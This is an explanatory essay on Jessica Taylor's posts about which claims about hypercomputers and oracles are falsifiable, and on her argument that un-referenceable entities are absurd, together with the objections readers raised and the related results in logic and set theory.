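# Jessica Taylor on hypercomputation, unreferenceable entities and the limits of metaphysics

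## The posts and the notions they rely on

Hypercomputation is the computation of functions that no ordinary computer program can compute, however much time and memory it has. The philosopher Jack Copeland coined the word, according to *Real Numbers and Hypercomputation* (2006). People disagree about whether nature allows hypercomputation, and about whether it makes sense to suppose that it might. Jessica Taylor took up the second question in a series of philosophical posts in early 2020, then turned to the more general question of what anyone can meaningfully say about the world.

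Taylor has bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science from Stanford and was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its mathematical work on AI safety. Her interests include decision theory, the foundations of mathematics and "naturalized agency", the study of agents as parts of the world they reason about.

In the first post, of 7 February 2020, Taylor argues that "this black box is a hypercomputer" can be a falsifiable hypothesis. In the second, of 17 February, she fixes a gap that a reader, Vanessa Kosoy, found in the first. The third gives an account of free choice, causation and physics that starts from an agent's observations and actions, a view Taylor calls critical agentialism. The fourth, *Puzzles for physicalists*, lists questions that she thinks an objective, physics-first picture of the world handles badly. In the fifth,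 *The absurdity of un-referenceable entities*, she answers readers who objected that she had shown something about reference, the relation between an expression and what it picks out, but nothing about the world itself.

The posts appear to form two projects, one in the theory of computation and one in metaphysics, but they share the question of what makes a claim meaningful to an agent who can only observe, compute and act. In a comment under *The absurdity of un-referenceable entities*, Taylor gives a loose answer for references to classes of things. To be meaningful to an agent, such a reference "must in some way be related to that agent", for instance to its observations or actions. In the hypercomputation posts, she uses a much stricter relation, falsifiability, and claims exact enough to test against it.

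### Turing machines, oracles and hypercomputers

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer program with unlimited time and memory. Alan Turing described it in 1936 as a device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time, following a finite table of rules. It can compute anything that a program in any modern language can, though not necessarily as fast.

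The halting problem is the task of deciding, for every program, whether it ever stops. No program can do this. Suppose some program H could. Then one could write a program D that runs H on D's own text (a standard trick gives a program access to its own text), loops forever if H outputs "halts", and stops if H outputs "never halts". H is wrong about D either way, so no such H exists.

Running a program and waiting solves half of the halting problem, because it can confirm that the program halts but not that it runs forever. A program still running after a billion steps might halt later or never. Much of what Taylor proves comes from this asymmetry.

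An oracle is a black box that answers questions of a fixed kind, whether or not a program could answer them. A halting oracle correctly tells whether any given program halts. A hypercomputer is anything that can compute something no Turing machine can, so a halting oracle would be a hypercomputer. The arbitration oracles in Taylor's second post are weaker because their task is easier, but no program can do that task either.

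All this is easy to write down, but Taylor grants that a definition in the notation of arithmetic or set theory does not show that anyone can conceive of the thing defined. Some mathematicians hold that even the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that the usual axioms leave undecided, has no meaningful truth value, and they could take the same view of a halting oracle. A physical picture therefore helps, and general relativity provides one.

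Certain solutions of Einstein's equations, the Malament–Hogarth spacetimes, contain a path along which a traveller lives through an infinite stretch of time, yet the whole journey lies in the past of some point off the path. Suppose that a computer travels along this path, running a program, and sends a signal if the program halts. An observer reaches the point after a finite time. If the program halts at any step, the signal has arrived by then, so the absence of a signal shows that the program never halts. This method doesn't require anyone to measure anything with infinite precision. Many other proposals for hypercomputation rely on real numbers, whose decimal expansions can be infinite, and *Real Numbers and Hypercomputation* is a sceptical treatment of unrestricted appeals to them.

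It is unclear whether any of this is physically possible. The computer would need unlimited memory, because with *n* bits it has only 2ⁿ possible states and must halt or enter a loop within that many steps, so infinite time would not help. It would also have to run forever without breaking. All the heat it gave off over that infinite time would reach the observer in a finite time, which may well destroy the spacetime the scheme depends on. More generally, a complete description of a Malament–Hogarth spacetime at one moment does not determine what happens everywhere else, and if the strong cosmic censorship conjecture is true, no physically reasonable spacetime is like that.

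Computable physical laws rule out hypercomputers only under further assumptions. Suppose that the laws are computable and cover everything that happens, that the state of the universe at one moment fixes the rest, and that a simulation needs that state only to finite precision. A Turing machine could then simulate the whole universe, including any hypercomputer in it. No Turing machine can simulate a hypercomputer, so such a universe contains none. The argument fails without the assumption that one moment fixes the rest. General relativity has computable equations, yet some of their solutions would allow hypercomputation.

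Taylor only needs the picture to be imaginable. She concludes that nobody should rule out hypercomputation in advance as meaningless, though she allows that it may be unlikely given what we know about physics.

### Falsifiability and meaning

Karl Popper proposed falsifiability as a way to distinguish scientific hypotheses from pseudoscience. Runestone Academy's textbook section *Falsifiability* gives a common reading, on which a hypothesis is falsifiable if, were it wrong, some practicable experiment would contradict it. Taylor drops the requirement that the test be practicable. In her idealized setting, a claim is falsifiable if, were it false, some finite observation or computation would show this, however long it took.

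The model case is a universal law of the form "for all *n*, *p*(*n*)", where *n* can be 0, 1, 2 and so on, and *p* is a test that always finishes. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has this form. If such a law is false, some *n* fails the test, and anyone can refute the law by running the test on that *n*. Taylor notes that without oracles, the falsifiable hypotheses are exactly the ones of this form. "Program M never halts" is one of them, because it is equivalent to "for all *n*, M has not halted by step *n*".

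Conversely, a claim is verifiable if, supposing it true, some finite observation or computation would show it to be true. "Program M halts" is verifiable and in general not falsifiable. Some claims are neither. If a sealed box prints a 0 or a 1 every second for ever, a single 1 falsifies "it will never print a 1" and verifies "it will print a 1 some day", but no finite stretch of output verifies or falsifies "it will print infinitely many 1s".

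Verificationism goes further and holds that an untestable claim has no meaning. In the strict form associated with the logical positivists of the 1920s and 1930s, the test had to be one that could verify the claim. Popper thought an unfalsifiable claim was outside science but could still be meaningful.

In her two hypercomputation posts, Taylor treats falsifiability as sufficient for meaning and leaves open whether it is necessary. If "this box is an oracle of such-and-such a kind" is falsifiable, then it is meaningful on any account of meaning at least as generous as the falsifiability criterion. She aims this argument at empiricists, who are inclined to accept the premise that falsifiable claims are meaningful but to be suspicious of the conclusion. Neither post relies on the converse, that a claim nobody could falsify is meaningless, and in her later account of agency she says that an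 agent may believe in unfalsifiable entities. A claim about an oracle too strong for anyone to falsify may therefore still be meaningful, but this argument can't be used to defend it.

An old objection to criteria of this kind is that an empty claim can be attached to a testable one, as in "all swans are white, and the Absolute is perfect". A black swan would contradict that sentence, so on the common reading the whole sentence is falsifiable, even though nothing could test the part about the Absolute. Taylor's stricter definition excludes it. She requires that *if the claim is false*, an observer could in principle find out, whichever way it is false. If only the part about the Absolute were false, no observer could. This strictness also makes her task harder, because with some oracles an observer could detect one kind of wrong answer but never the other.

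### The opposing view

Sixteen years earlier, on a mailing list for the foundations of mathematics, the logician Martin Davis had bluntly stated the position Taylor argues against. He wrote that nobody can hope to see more than a finite number of a machine's outputs, so any attempt to confirm that a supposed hypercomputer is genuine would be "fraught with difficulty". *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation* opens with a comic scene about the same difficulty. Engineers unveil the world's first hypercomputer and guarantee that its output is an infinite sequence no Turing machine could produce. However long the audience stays, it sees only a finite piece of the sequence, and every finite piece is the beginning of infinitely many computable sequences as well as of uncomputable ones. Put more crudely, for any finite list of halting questions, a printed card with the right answers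 works as well as an oracle for that list.

Some treat this as a problem of method. In *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?*, Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil (2007) ask how one could validate in practice that a hypercomputer performs better than the known discrete models of computation. The philosopher Neil Tennant went much further in a message that Jones (2004) quotes and answers in *Davis's reply to Ord re hypercomputation*. Tennant suggested that the truth in such a matter, if there is one, must be knowable. Then if nobody could know "This device is a hypercomputer" to be true, there is "NO FACT OF THE MATTER" about whether it is. Davis's wording, by contrast, allows a device to be a hypercomputer without anyone ever being sure of it.

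Jones replied that the claim is as knowable as any other empirical generalisation. If we can know that special relativity is true, we could know that some object is a hypercomputer. The claim would also pass even fairly stringent empiricist tests of meaning, since it is easy to see how it might be falsified.

The comparison with relativity seems to me the stronger half of that reply. No finite set of measurements verifies relativity either, so anyone who agrees with Tennant about hypercomputers needs to explain why laws of nature don't face the same problem.

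Timothy Chow had already raised a milder version of the worry on the mailing list. His proposed "Finite Verification Thesis", which Ord quotes in *Re: The Myth of Hypercomputation* (2004), is that computations that admit a finite physical verification confer a certainty that other computations cannot. One can accept this thesis and still side with Jones, because a less certain claim can be just as meaningful.

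Jones was too hasty about falsification. The bare claim that a device is a hypercomputer means only that it computes something no Turing machine can. No finite output contradicts this, since every finite output has uncomputable continuations, so the claim is as hard to falsify as to verify. A claim that specifies what the device computes has a better chance of being falsified, because a single answer can be wrong. Taylor specifies the task in her posts, first with constructive halting oracles, which also give a number of steps for each program that halts, and then with arbitration oracles. She also describes the observation that would expose a fraud.

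### Peano arithmetic and its nonstandard models

To show that a program halts, one can give the number of steps it takes, which anyone can check. What counts as a number therefore matters, and the usual axioms do not fully determine it.

Those axioms are Peano arithmetic, or PA. They provide a first number, 0, a next number after each number, and rules for adding and multiplying. They also include induction: if 0 has a property that can be expressed in the language of arithmetic, and the property passes from each number to the next, then every number has it. The axioms are meant to describe the familiar series 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, but other structures also satisfy them. These nonstandard models contain the familiar series plus extra "numbers", each larger than every ordinary number. No property that can be expressed in the language of PA holds of all the extra numbers and none of the ordinary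 ones.

One example is a program that searches all possible proofs from the axioms of PA for a proof that 0 = 1, and halts if it finds one. If PA is consistent, the program runs forever, but Kurt Gödel showed that PA then cannot prove that it does. So the false axiom "this program halts" can be added to PA without producing a contradiction, and any consistent set of axioms of this kind has a model, meaning a structure in which the axioms are true. In that model the program halts after some number of steps. The number must be one of the model's extra numbers, because the program is still running after 0 steps, 1 step or any other ordinary number of steps. A box whose answers followed such a model would report that the program halts, and nobody reasoning from PA alone could prove the report wrong.

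## Which claims about hypercomputers can be falsified

The claim "this box is a halting oracle" is false if the box outputs "never halts" for a program that halts, or "halts" for a program that runs forever. An observer can always detect the first kind of error by running the program for long enough. Running the program can't expose the second kind, though for some programs a proof that they run forever can. No algorithm can detect every error of the second kind, because it would have to confirm, for every program that runs forever, that it does so. Running that algorithm alongside the program itself would then solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

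Looking for contradictions among the box's answers also doesn't help an observer who reasons from PA if those answers follow a nonstandard model. So the claim is not falsifiable in Taylor's sense.

### Boxes that also give a number

In her first post, Taylor considers a stronger requirement for the box, that it be a constructive halting oracle. Such an oracle answers either "never" or a number of steps within which the program must halt. Suppose a program halts at step 7. Running it for seven steps refutes the answer "never", and running it for five refutes the answer 5. The answer 9 is correct, since the number only has to be large enough. If a program loops forever, running it for 1,000 steps refutes the answer 1,000. A finite computation can therefore refute any wrong answer, so the claim "this box is a constructive halting oracle" is falsifiable. A box that met this requirement would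 also be a hypercomputer, since its answers would solve the halting problem.

The same method works for harder questions. One example is the statement that a program that runs forever prints only finitely many 1s, meaning there is an *x* such that for all *y* greater than *x*, the program prints no 1 at step *y*. Even a halting oracle can't settle every statement of this form. Taylor's stronger box must defend its answer in what amounts to a game. If it answers "true", it must supply an *x*, and the user wins by finding a later step at which the program prints a 1. If it answers "false", the user picks any *x*, and the box must supply a later step at which the program prints a 1.

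Suppose the last 1 comes at step 400. The user can't refute the answer "true, *x* = 500", but can refute "true, *x* = 300" by pointing to step 400. The user can also refute "false" by picking 400, because the program prints nothing at whatever later step the box supplies. If the 1s never stop, the user can refute "true" for every *x*. Whenever the box's answer is wrong, the user has a winning sequence of moves and can find it by trying the possible sequences in turn. Taylor proves this for any number of alternations between "there is" and "for all", provided that the box's earlier moves don't depend on the user's later ones. A commenter recognised the construction as game semantics, in which a statement counts as true if a player called the Verifier can always beat a player called the Falsifier. Taylor's box chooses which role to play, and the user plays the other.

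### Kosoy's objection

The argument assumes that the box outputs a whole number. Kosoy objected that a realistic agent can observe only finitely many bits at a time, so a real box would have to print its number digit by digit, and the user wouldn't know how many digits to expect. In some nonstandard models of PA, a program that actually loops "halts" after an infinitely large number of steps. A fake oracle that follows such a model answers "halts" and, when the user asks for the number, prints digits forever. The user can never conclude that the printing has gone on too long, because a real step count can have any finite number of digits. Making the box announce the number of digits first would not help, since that number is also infinitely large in the model. The user also can't prove from PA that the program loops.

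Taylor replied that this was "really important" and that she had missed it. She added a note at the top of the post saying that it assumes an oracle that returns a standard natural number. Her proof is sound under that assumption, but an empiricist has little reason to grant the assumption. "This stream of digits will end" is like "this program halts" in that it can be verified but not, in general, falsified.

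Kosoy regarded the problem as a special case of a general theorem about testable hypotheses, but added that the theorem allows incomplete hypotheses, which do not fully specify the box's behavior. Her example was "this box is a halting oracle in some model of PA".

### Arbitration oracles

Taylor's second post considers programs that output 0 or 1 if they halt. An arbitration oracle answers every question about such a program with a single bit. It must give the program's actual output if the program halts, and may give either bit if the program never halts. The oracle can therefore be wrong only about programs that halt, and running the program exposes any such error.

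A falsifiable claim about a box need not be a claim about a hypercomputer, since "this box always answers 0" is also falsifiable. Taylor therefore also has to show that no ordinary program is an arbitration oracle. If some program O were one, we could write a program N that runs O on N's own text and outputs the opposite bit, so that N = 1 − O(N). O always answers, so N always halts, and O must therefore give N's output correctly. That requires O(N) = 1 − O(N), which is impossible for a bit. The contradiction does not arise for an arbitration oracle that is not a program, because N would have to query it, and the oracle only has to be right about ordinary programs, which do not query oracles.

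So there is a falsifiable hypothesis, stated in terms of single bits, that is true only of hypercomputers. Kosoy's objection does not touch it.

A reader, cousin_it, pointed out that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had already described the same task in 2011, in *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, as the "consistent guessing problem". Aaronson used the fact that no program solves it to give a short proof of J. B. Rosser's version of the incompleteness theorem. Under that theorem, no consistent formal system that can describe programs settles every question about them. If one did, a program could solve the guessing problem by searching for a proof or a disproof that a given program outputs 1, and answering according to whichever it found first. Its guesses would be right for every program that halts as long as the system was consistent, even if some of the system's theorems were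 false.

### A ceiling

Taylor then argues that no stronger yes-or-no box is falsifiable. Aaronson's connection is that a complete, consistent theory would yield consistent guesses, and her argument uses the converse, that consistent guesses yield a complete, consistent theory.

Let P be a property claimed for a box, such as being a halting oracle. Assume that P can be expressed in the language of PA with an added symbol for the box's answers, and that PA does not contradict the existence of a box with P. We go through all the statements in this language one at a time. For each, we write a program that searches for proofs from PA, P and the statements adopted so far. It outputs 1 if it finds a proof of the statement, 0 if it finds a disproof, and otherwise runs forever. We ask the arbitration oracle about this program, then adopt the statement if the answer is 1 and its negation if the answer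 is 0. Neither choice can introduce a contradiction. An answer of 1, for example, means that the program does not output 0, so no disproof exists.

The result is a completion of PA, a consistent set of statements that settles every question in the language. Those questions include what the box answers to any given query, so the procedure determines all the answers of a fake box. An arbitration oracle can therefore supply the answers for a fake halting oracle, or for a fake of something stronger, and a user who reasons from PA will never prove that the box is fake.

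A commenter doubted that consistency with PA was the right standard, since people might adopt a stronger theory on grounds of simplicity, and that might allow "some weaker probabilistic version of falsification" for boxes above the ceiling. The reply was that someone who weighs hypotheses by simplicity would probably favour a real hypercomputer over an arbitration oracle imitating one, but only by a constant factor. If the imitation is good, further answers from the box don't increase that factor, so this shifts the odds but is not a refutation. The reply seems right about probability, but it leaves open whether a user with stronger axioms could raise the ceiling.

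### The older theory

By 1972, logicians had worked out most of what is needed to answer this question. A yes-or-no box's answers to questions 1, 2, 3 and so on can be written as an infinite sequence of bits. A falsifiable claim about the box then corresponds to the set of sequences that a particular computable test never rejects. Logicians call such a set effectively closed.

*The Prehistory of the Subsystems of Second-Order Arithmetic* (2016) traces a series of results on how weak a member of such a set can be. Georg Kreisel showed that every nonempty effectively closed set has a member that a program with a halting oracle can compute. In 1960 Joseph Shoenfield showed that every such set has a member strictly weaker than a halting oracle. In 1972 Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved the low basis theorem, that every such set has a "low" member, meaning that the halting problem for programs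 that consult it is no harder than the ordinary halting problem. No low sequence can yield a halting oracle, because the halting problem for programs that consult a halting oracle is strictly harder than the ordinary one.

If a falsifiable claim about a yes-or-no box is true of any box, it is therefore true of some box too weak to solve the halting problem. Another theorem of Jockusch and Soare, which *The reverse mathematics of Ramsey-type theorems* (2016) describes as surprising, extends this from the halting problem to any single uncomputable problem. Every arbitration oracle is uncomputable, but for any given uncomputable problem, there is an arbitration oracle that doesn't help solve it.

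The theory also supports Taylor's ceiling without relying on PA. An arbitration oracle can compute a member of any nonempty effectively closed set of bit sequences. So if a yes-or-no claim is falsifiable, an arbitration oracle is enough to build a box that satisfies it. This holds whichever axioms people need to prove that the test works. Stronger axioms may let a user catch some fakes that can't be caught using PA, but they don't raise the ceiling.

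These limits don't apply to whole-number answers, and Kelly and Schulte (1995) explained why in *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*, a quarter of a century before Taylor's posts. They asked whether a computer can refute a theory whose predictions it can't compute. Suppose first that the theory fixes every observation and that each observation is a single bit. To compute the seventh bit, the computer runs the refutation test on all the sequences of length 7, then 8, then 9 and so on, and discards those that the test rejects. Each length has only finitely many sequences. If the theory predicts a 1 in seventh place, the test eventually rejects every infinite sequence with a 0 there. Kőnig's lemma says that an infinite tree with finitely many branches at each point must contain an infinite path, so at some finite length all the sequences with a 0 in seventh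 place have been discarded. The remaining sequences all have a 1 there, which gives the computer the theory's prediction.

This gives a second proof that "this box is a halting oracle" is not falsifiable, even by users who cross-examine the box. The claim determines every answer the box must give, so a test that refuted it whenever it was false would make those answers computable. "This box is an arbitration oracle" avoids the problem because it doesn't specify the answers about non-halting programs.

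If each observation can be any whole number, there are infinitely many sequences even of length 1, and the computer can't go through them all. Kelly and Schulte construct a refutable theory that fixes every observation although no formula of arithmetic defines its predictions. They pair each prediction with an extra number that lets a computer check it. The number of steps in a constructive halting oracle's answer also lets a computer check that answer. If the box has to print that number in digits, each observation is again one of finitely many, but the stream of digits may go on forever, and Kosoy's fake depends on that possibility.

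### How much weaker, and a second oracle

Aaronson asked in the comments on his post whether consistent guessing is strictly easier than the halting problem. Andrew Drucker posted a proof that it is, then found and repaired a gap in it. Taylor found his write-up hard to understand and published her own proof on 20 May 2024, in *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem*. A commenter there identified the result as a special case of the low basis theorem.

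Her proof rests on a lemma about programs that consult a guessing oracle, which is another name for an arbitration oracle. If such a program halts whichever guessing oracle it consults, an ordinary search can confirm this. Taylor writes axioms that describe the permitted answers and the program's steps, and shows that "the program halts" can be proved from them exactly when it halts with every guessing oracle, so the search only has to find that proof.

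If some method turned every guessing oracle into a halting oracle, any program that consults a halting oracle could use a guessing oracle instead. Whenever such a program halts, an ordinary search would then confirm it. A halting oracle could determine whether that search succeeds, and so decide the halting problem for programs that consult a halting oracle. This is impossible for the same reason that no program decides the ordinary halting problem.

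The lemma is also relevant to a question left open in 2020. In the second post, Taylor argues that having an arbitration oracle doesn't help a user test the box, because a single arbitration oracle can imitate both the user's oracle and the box. A commenter noticed that in this imitation one hidden mechanism controls both, whereas a real user might have an oracle that the fake box has no information about. Taylor thought it unlikely that two oracles would help more than one but was "not sure exactly how to prove this", and the thread ends without a proof.

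The commenter was right to worry, since some arbitration oracles do help the user expose a fake halting oracle. Suppose the user's arbitration oracle happens to answer 1 for every program that never halts, and a fake halting oracle answers "halts" for a looping program K. The user writes a program that runs K and outputs 0 if K halts. The arbitration oracle answers 1 for this program. That answer would be wrong if K halted, so K must run forever, and the user knows the halting oracle is fake. With another arbitration oracle, the answer might be 0, and the user would learn nothing.

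The claim counts as falsifiable with an arbitration oracle's help only if the test would expose every fake, whichever arbitration oracle the user had. The 2024 lemma rules this out for claims above the ceiling. Its proof still works if the program also consults the box, so an ordinary search that consults only the box could replace any such test, and the claim would have been falsifiable without the arbitration oracle.

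### Davis's objection

None of this shows how anyone could confirm that a box is a hypercomputer. Davis argues in *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation* that some ordinary program can produce any given finite run of outputs, and this applies fully to arbitration oracles.

However, Taylor's proof lets the user eliminate such programs one at a time. Suppose a sceptic suggests that the box is running a program Q, which always gives an answer. The user writes a program that runs Q on the program's own text and outputs the opposite bit. The user then runs this program and asks the box about it. If the box gives the same answer as Q, it is wrong and is not an arbitration oracle. If it gives the other answer, it is not running Q. The user can test any particular computable explanation of the box this way, but infinitely many candidates remain after any number of rounds, so Davis's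 statement stays true.

Some people think the objection proves too much. Chow (2004), in *The Myth of Hypercomputation*, liked the argument but worried that it also shows he can never know that an ordinary computer is "really computing" the product of two numbers. Toby Ord, following Copeland, similarly replied that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can also produce the right values for any finite range of inputs, so the argument would rule out Turing machines along with hypercomputers.

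Leitsch and colleagues point out that ordinary computers do have one advantage. Anyone can learn how a digital computer works and, at least in principle, verify its code for all inputs. A hypercomputer of unknown origin might offer only inputs and outputs, and they compare a person faced with one to Laplace confronted with a modern digital clock. The hypercomputer could not make up for this by proving all its answers. Only a proof could show that a program never halts, and no computable proof system proves this for every such program.

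Leitsch and colleagues suggest testing the box on a finite set of solved problems. One wrong answer would falsify the claim. If the box answered every problem correctly, and took no longer on those whose known proofs are complicated, that would not verify the claim, but it would suggest that the box was doing something other than searching for proofs.

Chow also describes a case in which nobody knows the answer beforehand. Someone asks a supposed halting oracle whether a search for a contradiction in the axioms of set theory, plus an assumption about enormous infinite sets, would ever halt, and the machine prints "No". Chow asks whether this should raise one's confidence in the axioms, the physical theory behind the machine, or neither. Falsifiability isn't enough to answer this. Finding a contradiction would prove the machine wrong, but until someone does, how far to trust the "No" depends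 on how strong the reasons are for believing the physical theory.

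## Whether anything can be beyond all reference

In the hypercomputation posts, Taylor asks what an agent can find out about a box in front of it. In *Puzzles for physicalists* she asks how the agent's words refer to the box, or to anything else. "My phone" refers to different phones depending on who is speaking. Philosophers call expressions like this indexicals. Taylor infers that ordinary reference doesn't depend on globally unique descriptions. Speakers could replace indexicals with descriptions that anyone could use, such as "the phone belonging to Jessica Taylor" for "my phone" or "the dog at such-and-such a latitude and longitude" for "the dog over there". But a very large universe may contain a twin Earth with a dog at the same latitude and longitude. A longer description could rule out the twin, but people talk about the right dog without giving one.

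She compares this to a computer referring to itself. The address 127.0.0.1 always means "this computer" and works without an Internet connection. A machine that used a globally unique address to reach its own files would send requests through the network unnecessarily. Taylor, who credits the book *On the Origin of Objects* for this line of thought, concludes that people resolve even the most objective-looking references, including "the physical world", from their own position. If that phrase means "whatever causes our experimental results", the results are the ones that reached us.

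She also says that global addresses grow unwieldy as the space they cover grows. This argument is weak, because the length of an address grows only with the logarithm of the space's size, and about 270 bits are enough to identify any cubic metre of the observable universe. A better reason for her conclusion is that coordinates need an origin, and someone has to point at something to say where the origin is.

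Several readers accepted some of this but denied that it mattered. Donald Hobson thought references were "about agents, not about the world". Another reader said Taylor had shown that reference needs a standpoint, but not that "entities in themselves" do.

### Taylor's reply

In *The absurdity of un-referenceable entities*, Taylor restates the objection as the claim that limits on reference aren't limits on the world, since the world may have parts that nobody can refer to. Her answer has two premises and a conclusion:

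1. Anyone who says that un-referenceable things exist is referring to those things.
2. Whatever someone refers to is referenceable.
3. So the things would be both referenceable and un-referenceable, and the claim contradicts itself.

She concludes that no un-referenceable things exist.

Taylor argues that people can refer to a thing before they can conceptualize it. Nobody in the Middle Ages had a concept of caesium or quantum entanglement, and we presumably lack concepts that later scientists will have. But a medieval thinker could have spoken of "those things that will be phenomena in 500 years". That phrase is vague, but it describes a way one might get to the things, for example by living long enough. Taylor calls it finitely vague, and calls "un-referenceable entities" infinitely vague.

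She finds a milder version of the same mistake in Immanuel Kant, who distinguished phenomena, things as they appear to us, from noumena, things as they are in themselves. Kant allowed that noumena might be given to some kind of intuition, though not to the senses. Taylor thinks it ironic that people now treat the physical world as noumenal, when by Kant's own criterion it is a phenomenon, known through observation. She also cites Friedrich Nietzsche, who argued that if you take away all of a thing's relationships, properties and activities, nothing is left. His argument counts against an object with no relations at all, but not against a stone in some inaccessible region that has plenty of relations to other stones there and none that would let us pick it out.

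### Classes and their members

The simplest objection is to the first premise. Several commenters said that "un-referenceable entities" names a class, and that one can refer to a class without referring to any of its members. For example, "There are grains of sand that nobody has ever singled out" is surely true, and it doesn't single out any grain. Replacing "has ever singled out" with "could ever single out" may make the sentence less certain, but it still doesn't refer to a particular grain.

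Taylor replied that "there exists an un-referenceable entity, which has properties x, y, and z" does look like a reference to a particular. A commenter answered that it still describes a class, which might have only one member. Taylor also replied that her argument applies to classes too, citing her requirement that a meaningful reference be related to the agent somehow. A reader found this too vague to assess.

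On this second reply, the phrase may be meaningless, but it isn't contradictory. The class of things nobody can refer to is related to us, if only by exclusion. If that relation is enough for reference, the phrase refers to the class while its members still can't be referred to, and there is no contradiction. Otherwise the phrase is meaningless, and a meaningless phrase can't contradict itself.

### Sense and reference

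The logician Gottlob Frege distinguished an expression's sense, roughly the way it presents something, from its reference, the thing it picks out. "Vampire" and "werewolf" have different senses although neither applies to anything. One commenter used this distinction against Taylor. If every intelligible noun phrase counts as a reference, then "un-referenceable objective reality" is a reference, but that doesn't settle whether it picks out an object. If a reference must succeed in picking something out, the phrase may not be one. The paradox arises only if one switches between these two meanings of "reference".

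Taylor had said elsewhere that in her sense "references need not have referents", so that "the nearest vampire" may be a valid reference. This makes it easy for her to call "the world" a reference. It also weakens the second premise, because using a phrase no longer shows that it refers to anything. She can still say that *if* "the un-referenceable thing" picked something out, that thing would not fit the description, but this shows only that the phrase never picks anything out.

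### Other agents and outside observers

One agent may be able to refer to things that another can't. Chris Leong, who wrote two posts in answer to Taylor, imagines a universe of two boxes that don't interact, where the agents in each box can refer only to what is in their own. Taylor agrees that this isn't absurd, but says it is absurd to believe that *you* can't refer to something you are talking about. She adds that if some agent is thinking about you, you can refer to it as "the one thinking about me", and through it to whatever it can refer to.

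Leong also distinguishes two ways of referring. Suppose a programmer and a manager are watching a sealed simulation that contains an artificial human and an artificial dog. The human sees the dog and refers to whatever is behind that appearance. The human can't refer to the programmer this way, but it can imagine a programmer watching a simulation, and the manager could recognise the imagined programmer as a stand-in for the real one. Leong calls this "Reference by Analogy". An entity can therefore be beyond the first kind of reference but still be referred to by analogy.

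One reply in the discussion was that once we fix a single notion of referenceability, it is again absurd to talk of un-referenceable things. This is true only of broad notions. If referring to a thing requires perceiving it or its effects, I can say without absurdity that there are things I can't refer to, since saying so doesn't require perceiving them. Taylor's argument needs a notion on which merely talking about things in general counts as referring to them. It is hardly surprising that nothing is beyond reference in that sense, and a physicalist has no reason to object.

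In another exchange, Leong argued that we can build a model containing things that we can refer to from outside but no one inside can, and then suppose that someone outside our universe can likewise refer to things we can't. Taylor asked how people who are part of the universe could speak as outside observers of it. She suspected that the argument relied on a "view from nowhere", a description of the world from no particular standpoint. Leong offered the example of video game characters, whom we can see although they can't see us. Taylor answered that even these are views from somewhere, since the camera in Super Mario Bros has a position, which the game keeps close to Mario, and two Mario Kart players whose characters are far apart need two screens. One can keep zooming out in space, in time, or from a simulation to whoever runs it, and think of the view from nowhere as the limit of this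 process, but Taylor isn't convinced that the limit is a coherent thing to refer to.

Taylor seems right about the camera, but Leong's supposition needs only an observer whose standpoint we can't occupy. We would describe that observer by its relation to us, as she requires, and it could still be aware of many things that we could never single out.

### Numbers without definitions

Some real numbers appear to be a proven example of things beyond all reference. A commenter asked whether Taylor would also call much of mathematics absurd, given that almost all real numbers have no name. Every definition is a finite string of symbols, so one can list all the definitions, shorter ones first. Georg Cantor showed that no list contains all the real numbers. Given any list, one can write down a number that differs from the first entry in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so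 on. So some real numbers must have no definition.

Hamkins, Linetsky and Reitz (2011), in *Pointwise Definable Models of Set Theory*, call this the "math-tea argument", because one might hear it at a good mathematics tea. They report that Hamkins's eight-year-old son objected that he could describe any number if someone first told him which one. The argument is sound for any fixed structure that is a set. For example, definitions that mention only the order, addition and multiplication of the real numbers pick out exactly the algebraic numbers, which are the solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients. So π has no definition in that language, though it has an easy one in a richer language.

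Building Cantor's extra number requires a list of the defined numbers, which means matching each definition with the number it defines. Set theory can't express that relation when definitions may use its full language and talk about all sets. Hamkins (2022) gives a short proof in *Every countable model of arithmetic or set theory has a pointwise-definable end extension*. For any sentence σ, the description "σ is the case, and *x* is the empty set" defines the empty set exactly when σ is true. If set theory could express which descriptions define which objects, it could therefore also express which sentences are true, but Alfred Tarski proved that no consistent theory of this kind can define its own truth.

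The gap is real, because if ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent, it has models in which every object has a definition. To build one, Hamkins and colleagues start from a model in which some definable rule puts all the sets in order, and discard everything that has no definition. Whenever some object has a given property, the rule picks out the first such object, so enough objects remain for the same sentences to stay true and for each remaining object to keep its definition. In the resulting model, the theorem that the real numbers are uncountable still holds, even though every real number has a definition. The model contains no list that matches numbers with definitions, so nobody reasoning inside it could carry out Cantor's construction.

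The result shows that counting alone can't settle whether every real number has a definition. It doesn't show that every one does, because other models contain undefinable real numbers. Hamkins also proves that any countable model of set theory can be extended to a larger one in which everything has a definition, including objects that had none before. Those objects are a little like Taylor's phenomena from 500 years in the future, which people can't describe yet but could from a better position.

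The reader cousin_it sided with Taylor. ZFC can't define its own notion of definability, so "there are numbers undefinable in ZFC" isn't a sentence of ZFC. The same is true of the system of everything you believe about mathematics, if it is consistent and at least as strong as ZFC. Another commenter pointed out that in a stronger theory, one can describe a model of ZFC from outside, collect the numbers definable in it, and refer to the rest. Leong's outside observer would be using such a theory, which can't define its own notion of definability either.

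Taylor agreed with cousin_it and added that undefinable real numbers are still "accessible" in an infinitary sense, as infinite strings of bits. She also said that ZFC can define the property of being a real number, and so can define the real numbers in aggregate. This second point concedes a good deal to the objectors to her first premise, who had asked for a way to refer to a class without referring to each member.

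Her last point draws on the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, which implies that if ZFC has a model, it has a countable one. The puzzle this raises, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skolem's Paradox*, is how a countable model can satisfy a sentence which "says that" there are uncountably many things. The usual answer is that "uncountable" inside the model means only that the model contains no list of those things. Taylor suggests that our formal systems may therefore be unable to refer to "truly uncountable sets". By the standard of her own post, she shouldn't say this, because the phrase "truly uncountable sets" is itself a reference.

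### "May as well be referring"

Taylor avoided that difficulty when she returned to the theorem in April 2024, in *Dequantifying first-order theories*. There she says that people who try to refer to uncountable structures "may as well" be referring to countable ones, as far as proofs are concerned. This claim is about what proofs can distinguish, and one can make it without referring to something and then declaring it beyond reference.

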